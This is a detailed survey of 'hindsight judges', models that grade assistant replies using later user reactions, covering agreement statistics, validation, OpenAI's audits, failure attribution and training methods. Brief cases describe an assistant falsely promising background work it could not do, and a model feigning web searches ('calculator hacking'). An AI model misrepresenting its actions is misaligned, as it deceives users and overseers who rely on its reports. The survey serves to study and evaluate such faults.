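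Two participants' cases show how a later rating can help. One confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. She confirmed this from another source and revised her rating. She could not have reported the mistake in her first rating because she believed the answer. Another participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. A hindsight judge would need what each person learned as well as the new score, because that was the useful evidence in both cases.

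### Why published agreement figures differ

Agreement between models' labels and people's labels has ranged from a kappa below 0.1 to 0.95, partly because the models were given different tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini decide whether the assistant had completed the user's main task in conversations from WildChat, a public collection. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rate satisfaction with each reply in coding conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label whether a student's next message to an AI tutor showed confusion or understanding.

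Two other studies graded the replies themselves. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had three models vote on whether each reply from a workplace chatbot succeeded. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the score a particular user had given each reply.

| Study | Basis of the people's labels | Agreement with the model |
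|---|---|---|
| Sharmin and colleagues | Two consecutive exchanges, without the model's labels | Kappa 0.92 to 0.95 for confusion, 0.87 for understanding |
| Zhang and colleagues | The reply and the wording of the user's next message | Over 87%, no kappa |
| Piskala and colleagues | Experts applying the models' written rules | Disagreement in 13% of conversations, no kappa |
| Wang and colleagues | The user's own experience, rated after the conversation | Weighted kappa 0.36 with the user's history, 0.08 to 0.20 for generic judges |
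| Hicke and Tomlinson | Two people's views on whether the task was completed | Kappa 0.29 and 0.12 (raw agreement 52% and 39%) |

The tutoring figures are high partly because the question is narrow. A message counts as confused if the student repeats a question, rephrases the same difficulty or makes the same error again, all of which are visible in the text. Nobody had to decide whether the tutor's explanation was correct. The figures are therefore evidence that the model can read students' reactions, but they don't test whether it can grade replies.

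Completion is harder to define. The two people who labelled WildChat conversations agreed on 62% of them, a kappa of only 0.25. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the model often answered "incomplete" when the user had no concrete task, such as when someone wrote only "Hi". When people disagree this much, the evaluator should clarify the question before drawing conclusions about the model.

The model's kappa with the first person (0.29) is higher than the kappa between the two people, even though its raw agreement is lower (52% against 62%), because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Solving the kappa formula for expected chance agreement gives 32% for the model and the first person, and 49% for the two people.

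The choice of conversations also affects measured agreement. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled by the model's label, which gave its rarer labels more weight than they have in WildChat as a whole. After correcting for this, they estimated that the first person would agree with the model on 72% of all conversations, up from 52% in the sample, and the second on 81%, up from 39%, which reversed their order. But the corrected figures are raw agreement, which is easy to achieve when most conversations have the same label, as it was for a judge that reached 95% by approving every train recommendation.

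Sharmin and colleagues drew 100 of their 150 test pairs at random and chose the other 50 to include more of the rare or ambiguous categories. They warn that agreement on the combined set doesn't represent the whole collection, in which only 11% of student messages showed confusion. Adding examples of a rare category usually raises kappa, so agreement on ordinary messages might be lower.

The 87% figure comes from reviewers who checked a fifth of the 378 coding conversations. They looked in the user's next message for words such as "no" and "don't", thanks, and complaints about errors, and combined these cues with their own view of the reply. Their labels therefore mix the user's reaction with the reviewers' judgment of quality. It is also unclear how close two scores on the five-point scale had to be to count as agreeing. In a separate test on 112 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found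 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to rate satisfaction higher than student annotators did.

The workplace chatbot study comes closest to testing a hindsight judge, because it prompts each model to grade a reply using both the reply and the follow-ups. The 13% covers disagreements about reply quality and about where a new request began. Since the experts applied the same written rules as the models, the result shows that both could follow them. If the rules treat every complaint as a failure, both will mark a reply as a failure even when the complaint resulted from bad luck.

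### A prefix-only judge against users' own ratings

Wang and colleagues used 1,833 conversations in Chinese about planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. The 115 users rated each reply after the conversation ended, so they knew how it had gone. The judge saw only the conversation up to the reply, the reply itself and background about the task and the user. A hindsight judge might match these ratings better, but some of the improvement could come from sharing the users' hindsight, including any bias it caused.

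Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. Generic judges scored 0.08 to 0.20. A simple method that copied the user's rating of a similar earlier reply scored 0.30, which suggests that these ratings depend heavily on who gives them. The best judge scored 0.36 using a summary of how the user had rated replies in other kinds of task and an extra step that adjusted its scores to fit that user's habits.

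The same judge was still poor at finding the replies that disappointed users. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.37 for replies rated 3 or lower. Such replies made up 16% of the full collection, and at that rate a judge that flagged every reply would score 0.27. Most of the generic judges scored below 0.27.

These results come from an 8-billion-parameter model, and stronger models did somewhat better on a smaller set of users. The results also cover only satisfaction. Adjusting a judge to each user's habits makes sense when predicting ratings, but not when checking whether a reply was correct, because a wrong timetable is wrong however generously the user rates.

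### Missing and misleading reactions

Researchers have found user feedback noisy as training data, and it is noisy as a reference label too. It is also often missing. In the workplace study, the models judged that 22.3% of users' requests had failed, yet users gave explicit negative feedback in only 0.9% of conversations with one exchange and 2.65% of longer ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts requests and the others count conversations, and the failure rate relies on the models' own labels. Even so, the gap is too large to treat users' silence as approval.

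Even people who keep writing may not reveal much. Sharmin and colleagues looked at the 1,718 messages students sent next after the tutor had replied to a confused message. Of these, 443 showed renewed confusion, 201 counted as understanding, and 1,074 showed neither. An evaluator who has to label each message satisfied or dissatisfied will be guessing in most cases.

Another 194 confused messages had nothing after them, so the student may have understood or given up. A change of subject is just as ambiguous. The study counted it as understanding when the student showed no further confusion, but acknowledges that such a student may have postponed the problem or lost interest. For users who leave, it is safer to record the reaction as missing, keep the prefix-only score and ask a random sample of them what happened.

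A failed label can also be mistaken for a negative one. In the tutoring study, if the model failed three times to produce a label, the program recorded a zero in every category, the same record it would give a student who was not confused. A separate code for failed labels avoids this.

Sarcasm reverses the apparent meaning of a reaction. "Great, thanks, another train that doesn't exist" contains words of praise and thanks, so a judge that relies on those words may count it as approval. The evaluator can test for this by writing sincere and sarcastic versions of the same message and checking that the judge labels them differently.

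A new request can look like a correction. If the interview moves to the afternoon, the user may write, "No, I need the 2:10." The assistant's earlier recommendation was right for the original time, but a rule that treats "no" as dissatisfaction will mark it down. Annotators and judges should compare the reply with what the user had asked for when the assistant gave it, and use the later message only if it shows that the assistant misunderstood.

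Users can also be wrong. Suppose the 9:10 train runs on Saturdays but not Sundays, and on a Saturday the user writes, "That train doesn't run today." The assistant may apologize and suggest another train, so both speakers appear to agree that the first reply was wrong. The timetable is the only evidence here that doesn't depend on the user's mistake. It is harder to notice when a user accepts a wrong reply, as the participant did when she trusted the repealed policy until a colleague corrected her.

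Some groups may complain more readily than others. In an invented example, 5% of the replies to each of two groups are bad. Bad replies draw complaints 60% of the time in the first group and 20% of the time in the second. Even if nobody complains about a good reply, a judge that finds faults only through complaints will flag 3% of replies to the first group and 1% to the second, so the second group will appear better served when its replies are equally bad. Having experts label a random sample of each group's conversations, including those without complaints, would reveal the difference in recall.

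### What a flag means when bad replies are rare

A judge's precision depends on how common bad replies are. Suppose a judge flags 70% of bad replies (its recall) and leaves 95% of sound replies unflagged (its specificity). On a balanced test set of 1,000 bad and 1,000 sound replies, it flags 700 bad replies and 50 sound ones, so its precision is 700/750, or 93%.

Now suppose that 5% of an assistant's replies are bad.

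| 10,000 replies | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bad | 350 | 150 |
| 9,500 sound | 475 | 9,025 |
| Total | 825 | 9,175 |

Precision is now 350/825, or 42%, although the judge hasn't changed. Someone who relied on the balanced test would expect about 67 false alarms in every 1,000 flags but would get about 576.

The judge flags 8.25% of replies, which overstates the true rate of 5%. If f is the share of replies the judge flags and π is the share that are bad, then

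f = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1) = (0.0825 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 5%.

This correction needs accurate values for recall and especially specificity. If the evaluator estimated the 95% specificity from 200 sound replies, the uncertainty is about 3 percentage points either way. The true rate would be 0.4% if specificity were 92%, and 9.2% if it were 98%. With 2,000 sound replies, the uncertainty falls to about 1 point, and the true rate would be between 3.6% and 6.4%. Uncertainty about recall would widen both ranges.

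Recall and specificity must also be the same in the test set and in the conversations being measured. During the payment-site outage described earlier, complaints followed many more good replies, so a judge that relied on complaints would have had much lower specificity than on an ordinary day. A negative value for π is a clear sign of such a mismatch or of a poor estimate. If specificity is assumed to be 95%, any flagged rate below 5% would make π negative.

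### A validation protocol

Before sampling, the evaluator should decide which quantity the labels will measure and write down how to treat silence, changed requests and replies that are only partly wrong. The evaluator should first sample conversations at random, including those without complaints. If bad replies are rare, the evaluator should add replies that the judge has flagged, and can correct for these additions by weighting each reply by how many others it represents.

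In the example above, annotators might check 200 of the 825 flagged replies and 200 of the 9,175 unflagged ones. Each checked reply then represents about four flagged replies or about 46 unflagged ones. The annotators would expect to find about 85 bad replies in the flagged sample, enough to estimate precision to within about 7 points. They would expect only three in the unflagged sample, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 4.3%, so the judge's recall could be below 50% or above 90%. Annotators should therefore spend most of their time on unflagged replies. Their search is more efficient if they oversample unflagged replies that another signal marks as doubtful, such as a complaint or a low prefix-only score.

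Two people should label each reply independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's answers. To label decision quality, they should first see the prior context, the reply and the sources the assistant could have used. After recording a label, they can see facts from the later evidence, with the result removed, and revise the label. They also need a "cannot tell" option to match the judge's SAYS_NOTHING.

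A third person can settle disagreements, but the evaluator should keep the original labels and report how often the first two people agreed. Some disagreements will come from unclear rules. Piskala and colleagues attribute many of their disagreements to ambiguous guidelines and plan to use people's corrections to improve the models' prompts. Conversations used to improve the prompts are no longer an independent test, so the evaluator should calculate the final figures from new conversations.

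Results should cover the whole sample and subgroups, including those defined by language, topic, conversation length, whether the user complained, and how often the user talks to an assistant. Splitting by complaint would expose a judge that rates a reply as bad whenever the user complains. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat conversations most resembled those of the heaviest Copilot users, so results from a WildChat test set may not apply to people who rarely use an assistant.

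Each figure needs a confidence interval that accounts for several replies coming from the same person. One way to compute it is to resample whole users at random, with all their conversations, and recalculate the figure each time. A study the size of BITE has only eight people to resample, so the interval would itself be unreliable.

The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the judge model, its prompt or the assistant changes. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled conversations shows whether the judge has changed, but detecting changes in the users requires a fresh random sample. Over six months of 2024, the average number of messages Copilot users sent per conversation grew by about half, as did the complexity of what they wrote. Individual users changed little, and most of the shift came from new users with different habits, who would have been missing from a test set collected at the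 start.

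## Using hindsight judges to evaluate deployed models

Once a company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can run the judge on conversations that nobody has labelled. It might search them for faults that no one thought to test for, estimate how often the assistant goes wrong, or compare two assistants. The judge's mistakes matter least in searching, because people can check whatever it finds.

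### Starting from unhappy users

OpenAI has searched ChatGPT conversations this way, using only those from users whose settings allow it. In Sheahan's description, judge models first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then check whether something ChatGPT did wrong might have caused the change, and support the diagnosis with quotations. Finally, models group the diagnoses by theme. The judges aren't given a list of faults, so the search can find new ones.

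Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The spreadsheet macro mentioned earlier is the clearest case. A user asked for a macro to delete certain data, which could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote one that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. OpenAI counted the reply as a minor violation because the request was ambiguous from the start, which made the reply careless whatever happened next.

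In another case, the assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted that it couldn't do the work. The judge inferred that the promise was false from the contradiction between the assistant's messages, so the useful later evidence included the assistant's admission as well as the user's frustration.

In a third case, a user asked for help rewriting a message that pressed someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant complied, although it had earlier advised against asking for money. The judge caught this partly by luck. It flagged the conversation because the user mentioned their own distress, which the reply had not caused, so it might have missed a scammer who wrote calmly.

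### What the search leaves out

A reviewer who reads only conversations in which mood worsens will find violations about twice as fast, but may still miss most of them. Suppose mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The 1,000 conversations then contain 20 violations and the other 9,000 contain 90, so even a perfect judge that reads only the first group would find just 18% of the total. When the violation rate is twice as high in the conversations searched, the search covers half of all violations only if mood worsens in at least a third of conversations.

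The search is least likely to find users who were harmed but pleased, like the applicant whose weak cover letter the assistant called superb. The judges did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where the mood had worsened for some reason. Adding a random sample of other conversations would show how much the search misses.

Part of the doubling could come from how the conversations were labelled. The post does not explain who decided which conversations contained violations, or whether they had read the user's complaints first. If they had, outcome bias could have led them to find more violations in conversations with unhappy users. Labelling both groups with the later messages hidden would test this. Outsiders can't run that test because the conversations are private, and all the figures are OpenAI's own.

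### Checks on OpenAI's judges

To compare judge models, OpenAI built a test set from real conversations and from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Each judge rated the problems it found from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe), and human experts supplied the reference labels. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 did better than the still earlier o1, both on F1 and on how closely their severity ratings matched the experts'. Giving a judge more time to think also helped, though less. Sheahan attributes the higher F1 scores to better recall and concludes that o1 was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

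The test set contains a larger share of faulty replies than real traffic does, so its scores overstate the precision a judge would have in use. The ranking of judges could change too. Suppose one judge finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound replies, while another finds 70% and wrongly flags 3%. The first has the higher F1 if half the replies are faulty (0.90 against 0.81), but the second does if only 2% are (0.44 against 0.26). The first might still be better when people check every flag, because it misses fewer faults.

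Sheahan also checked whether the method reproduced known differences between models. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements, but a larger share of its problems concerned tone, which matched public complaints that it was less warm. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 on instruction following, conversational flow, honesty and correctness, as it had in OpenAI's internal tests. The reported differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

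This is reasonable evidence that the judges respond to real differences between sets of conversations, but weaker evidence that the replies caused those differences. People who had read that GPT-5 was cold may have been more likely to tell it so, so the conversations and the public complaints may not be independent. The models may also have had different users or served them at different times, the same problem that the payment-site outage created for models P and Q.

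The share of problems that concern tone can also be misleading. If 20 of a model's 100 faults concern tone and its successor halves only the other 80, tone faults rise from 20% to 33% of the total even though they are no more common. A stronger check would be to change an assistant for a random group of users, without telling them, and see whether the judges detect the change.

### Faults that lie between turns

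Some faults are visible only across several messages. In one of OpenAI's cases, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue when it could have just taken the next step. One such offer is harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders in South-East Asia. The assistant is in commercial use, but the conversations came from a program that generated orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Each conversation had five to nine customer messages. A built-in judge marked whether the assistant had understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its answers. It could also note a suspected bug. People then reviewed the full transcripts.

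In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check had caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none. Zhang and colleagues put the overall recall at roughly 18% but warned that the batches counted different things. The program also generated many difficult orders, so recall might be higher with ordinary customers.

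These figures describe the pass/fail check, which doesn't use the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the assistant crashes, doesn't answer or breaks a fixed rule. All 220 conversations passed, although the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no category for such faults, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as failures of brand voice.

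Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the faults and that the system then discarded its notes. This may overstate how often the judge detected real faults. When two people independently labelled 80 of the generated conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), but the judge had written notes on 57% of the conversations it judged. The two sets of conversations may differ, and each person missed defects that the other caught, but many of the notes were probably false alarms.

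The missed faults often depended on how one turn related to another. One customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and asks to confirm the order anyway, so the assistant has to check the allergy against what is already in the cart. Another asks the price of a flat white, then two questions about coffee, and then asks to confirm the order, referring to a proposal from three turns earlier. A reply that confirms the wrong thing can still be polite, fluent and in the brand's voice.

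Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge the cart before and after each turn, along with the open proposal and any allergies, and adding categories for faults in handling them. They have tested neither change. For a hindsight judge, the cart and the proposal belong in the prior context. Later evidence, such as a customer asking why there are two coffees in the order, can then point the judge to the relevant part of that context.

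### Finding where a failure began

A judge that finds a failure may also have to work out which step caused it. The main evidence on this comes from multi-step agents, not from chat. The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In each run, annotators marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models at first identified fewer than 10% of these steps. The prompt caused part of the difficulty. On the longer runs, numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%.

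Newer models are better at identifying the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five recent commercial models to do this, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge more help by having a model map which steps relied on which, then trace how an error spread.

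*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used JEV, the commercial judge model used in the household experiments, to check how each agent used information from earlier steps. This helps distinguish the step that introduces an error from the steps that repeat it. In one run, a program correctly identified Honolulu and Braintree as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake.

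The table shows how often each method named exactly the step that the annotators had marked.

| Method | Short runs (about 9 steps) | Long runs (about 29 steps) | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, five models (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% | 25–39% | – |
| One reading by JEV (Guo and colleagues) | 50% | 24% | – |
| JEV with checks on information use (Guo and colleagues) | 54% | 31% | – |
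| One reading, three other models (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 15–18% |
| Map of dependencies, same three models (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 49–53% |

The five commercial models' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long runs, which would make the gap between 25% and 39% four runs. The 15–18% in the fourth row may also understate those models' ability, because their answers were within one step of the marked step in 46–47% of runs and they may often have miscounted.

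The labels are uncertain too. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label doubtful in 14. In 9 of those, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In 7, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. Some runs had both problems. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear runs and only 7% of the doubtful ones, though both groups are very small.

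*Who&When Pro* avoids doubtful labels by replaying a successful run up to some point and inserting a fault there. On 300 of its runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact faulty step in 76–80% of cases, against 68–72% for a single reading. But inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues also found that some of the logs made the altered step identifiable. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, it was the only step that didn't match a second record of the agents' instructions. They removed that record before testing their method.

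Ma and colleagues test whether a judge has correctly identified the step that caused a failure by editing that step and rerunning the agents from there. This turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes on their two main sets of tasks. Different edits could each repair the same run, so a failure need not have a single decisive error. This test doesn't work in chat because we can't see how the user would have responded to an edited message, which is another reason to have the judge score a fixed target message. If the judge does have to choose among messages, a person can use its choice as a starting point for reading the conversation.

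### A recorded follow-up answers the old reply

Suppose a company wants to compare a new model with the one it replaced. It has the new model answer the same messages from its large store of conversations, then gives the judge each new reply with the recorded follow-up.

In the train example, the old model recommends the 9:10 and the user replies, "That train doesn't exist." The new model recommends an 8:40 that does run. The judge may still mark the new reply down because of the recorded complaint, which is about the 9:10. If the old reply was good, the judge may instead credit a bad new reply with the user's thanks for the old one.

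The recorded evidence o followed the old reply y, not the new reply y′, so the score s(x, y′, o) is for a conversation that never took place. Scoring y′ with hindsight requires o′, the evidence that would have followed y′, which the recording doesn't contain.

Recorded evidence remains useful if it doesn't depend on which reply the assistant sent. For example, a judge can check both models' replies against a timetable from that day. But if the company looks up facts only where users complained, the comparison will favour the new model. Suppose each model makes 50 mistakes in the same 1,000 conversations, all in different places. Users complained about the old model's mistakes but not the new model's, which they never saw. The company would find 50 mistakes by the old model and none by the new one, although the two are equally accurate. Checking facts in a random sample of conversations avoids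 this bias.

### Replaying conversations without their endings

OpenAI's method for forecasting a new model's faults discards the follow-ups. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) picked random user messages from ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 graded only that reply for 20 kinds of fault. After release, the same graders measured how often each fault occurred in real use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

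For faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's more usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, the replay was right in 92% of cases and the usual tests in 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

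The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. Starting from conversations with an older model contributed less to these errors. Without the differences between the systems, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

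The same graders produced both the forecast and the later measurement, so any fault they consistently overlook is missing from both. The forecast can therefore look accurate even if they miss nine faults in ten before and after release. The replay is also a form of prefix-only judging, which is weak at detecting faults that appear only in use.

Outsiders can run a similar comparison with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For each fault, they ranked the models by how often it occurred. These rankings had a moderate average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use. The predicted rates were much less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

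### Getting new follow-ups

The most direct way to obtain o′ is to assign new users to the two models at random and run the hindsight judge on what follows. On average, both groups then face the same outside events, such as storms and outages, and each follow-up responds to the reply its user actually received. The first replies are the easiest to compare because the conversations preceding later replies differ partly because of the models.

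Randomly assigning users to two models requires a lot of traffic. Suppose one model gives bad replies 5% of the time and the other 4%. With a perfect judge, an evaluator would need about 6,700 replies per model, each from a different user, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With a judge that finds 70% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the evaluator would need about 27,000 per model, because the judge's errors shrink the measured difference to 0.65 percentage points. Random assignment doesn't correct a judge that treats thanks as proof of quality, so a more flattering model could still score higher. The experiment also exposes real users to the new model, so the company should run the replay test first.

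**Simulating the user** avoids that exposure, but the simulated reactions need checking against real ones. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more than one turn did not clearly improve their forecasts. But their graders looked for faults in a single reply, so the result doesn't show whether simulated reactions would help a hindsight judge.

Tool results may be easier to simulate. In a separate experiment on coding work by OpenAI's employees, the same team had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. Another GPT-5.4 model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the simulator didn't have the extra access, the figure was 11.6%. A different judge might notice differences that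 GPT-5.4 missed.

The third option is to **train a prefix-only scorer on hindsight labels**. A scorer trained on the old model's conversations can rate a new reply without any follow-up. Pang and colleagues trained one for BlenderBot, using simple rules instead of a judge, and WildReward is a more recent trained scorer.

Such a scorer can apply a lesson from one conversation to another. After training on enough reports of lost data, it might give low scores to macros that delete rows without a backup. But it also learns the hindsight judge's mistakes, and its training labels cover only the old model's faults. If the new model starts using its browser as a calculator, the scorer may not penalize it. Measuring the scorer's errors on the new model requires hindsight labels from some of the new model's conversations, so the scorer reduces the need for fresh traffic but doesn't remove it.

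## Training models on hindsight judgements

Developers can use later evidence to train the assistant itself as well as a scorer. Chen and colleagues used a picture game to show that such training can work when users know the right answer and see each move immediately. Four newer methods try it on ordinary conversations, real or simulated. They turn what follows a reply into a reward, a reward model, a preferred rewrite, or a direct change in the probability of each word.

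### A verdict as the reward

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that works with files and tools on its user's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind the assistant while people use it. After each reply, the system waits for either the user's next message or the result of a tool the assistant called. A judge model then scores the reply +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

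The judge receives the reply, the next item, and a note of whether that item came from the user or a tool. It does not receive the user's request or any other prior context, so its score in the earlier notation is s(y, o), with no x. It is still instructed to decide whether the reply fulfilled the user's intent, though it can only infer that intent from the reply and the next item.

For user messages, thanks or moving on counts as +1, and a request to redo, correct or rephrase counts as −1. The judge should answer 0 if the follow-up is unrelated or ambiguous. In the prompt, a request for a change is always negative feedback, so "No, I need the 2:10" counts against the earlier recommendation even when only the time of the interview has changed.

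For tool results, a successful output counts as +1, and an error counts as −1 if the assistant's action caused it. The judge's prompt includes a reminder that the result did not exist before the call, so the assistant could not have known it, which is a sensible guard against hindsight. But this scoring can give +1 to a wrong call that runs without errors, such as looking up Saturday's timetable for a Sunday journey.

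A live user receives only one reply, so GRPO has no group average to subtract and uses the user's vote directly as the reply's credit. If an outage makes users complain about good replies, training makes those replies less likely, because no baseline corrects for the outage.

A vote of −1 doesn't show the model what to change, so a second prompt has the judge look for a useful correction in the follow-up. If it finds one, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, a user might complain that the assistant should have checked a file first, and the hint would be to read the file before answering. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has a copy of the model recalculate the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original reply. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those calculated with it.

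A poor hint can pull the model far from its usual wording and make training unstable. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints, and the system keeps the one that least changes the model's most likely tokens. The system also limits how much any one token can contribute to training.

To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users who needed help with school maths homework. A student disliked replies that looked machine-written, with bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" None of them revealed their preference in their first message. The table shows the average number of sessions, over five runs, that passed before the assistant's first reply suited the user in three consecutive sessions.

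| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores memories, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stores memories, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints worked best when the users shared a model, but with separate models it was no faster than storing memories. The hints-only figures are hard to interpret because many follow-ups contain no usable hint, and the system waits for 16 examples before each round of training. With hints picked at random from the candidates, a larger model took 16.1 sessions, about the same as with votes alone (15.8), so the benefit of hints depended on selecting them well.

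These simulated users were well suited to the method because each one asked for a revision whenever the reply broke a simple style rule. The follow-up therefore almost always reflected the reply rather than outside events.

Wang and colleagues also tested agents that work through many steps rather than chat. They added the judge's votes on individual steps to a reward for the final result. Accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on competition maths with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on computer-control tasks, where they tested the agent on its training tasks.

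### A reward model trained on follow-ups

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use later evidence only to make training labels. Their finished reward model scores a reply without using anything that came after it, like the model Pang and colleagues trained for BlenderBot.

The labels come from follow-ups in WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. For the full dataset, the same model sorted follow-ups into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level.

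Peng and colleagues then relabelled as positive about 12,310 neutral follow-ups that were close in wording to a positive message within two turns. They also corrected about 572 labels in cases where users had complained because the assistant properly refused a harmful request. After discarding the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 labelled replies.

The reward model learns the four remaining levels in order, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction). For each reply it estimates three probabilities, that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

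R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. The method doesn't assume that the gap between rejection and correction is as large as the gap between engagement and satisfaction.

Reward-model benchmarks mostly test how often a model picks the better of two replies. The next table compares the 8-billion-parameter WildReward with eight existing reward models.

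| Benchmark | WildReward | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 70.5–92.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WildReward did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore length and style, and on correctness. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about answers that are long and wrong, which would teach the model not to reward length. That is plausible, but WildReward also started from Qwen3, which is newer than the base models of many of its rivals and could also explain the result. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen3 model trained on ordinary preference pairs, which would have separated the two explanations.

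They also used WildReward to train an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The assistant wrote eight replies to each of about 20,000 prompts, and WildReward picked the best and worst reply to each. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the assistant more likely to write replies like the best ones and less likely to write replies like the worst. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an older reward model, ArmoRM, picked the replies. Scores rose both on maths problems with checkable answers and on benchmarks that rely on a model judge.

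### Preferences built from corrections

A user who follows up with "add some statistics" is saying how the reply could be better. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, have a model revise its reply to follow such a correction. They then use the two replies for DPO training, with the revision as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one.

In symbols, let y⁺ be the revision and y⁻ the original, let π be the model in training, and let π₀ be a frozen copy of it from before training. DPO increases

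log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)],

with every probability conditional on the conversation before the reply. The correction itself is not part of that input, so the model has to learn to give the better reply without being asked twice. Jin and colleagues do add a "persona", a summary of the user's tastes that a model writes from their conversation history.

The team did not want to train on WildChat's original replies, which came from GPT models, so it replaced them with replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and left the users' messages unchanged. The data therefore have the problem of recorded follow-ups described earlier, because the users were correcting the original replies.

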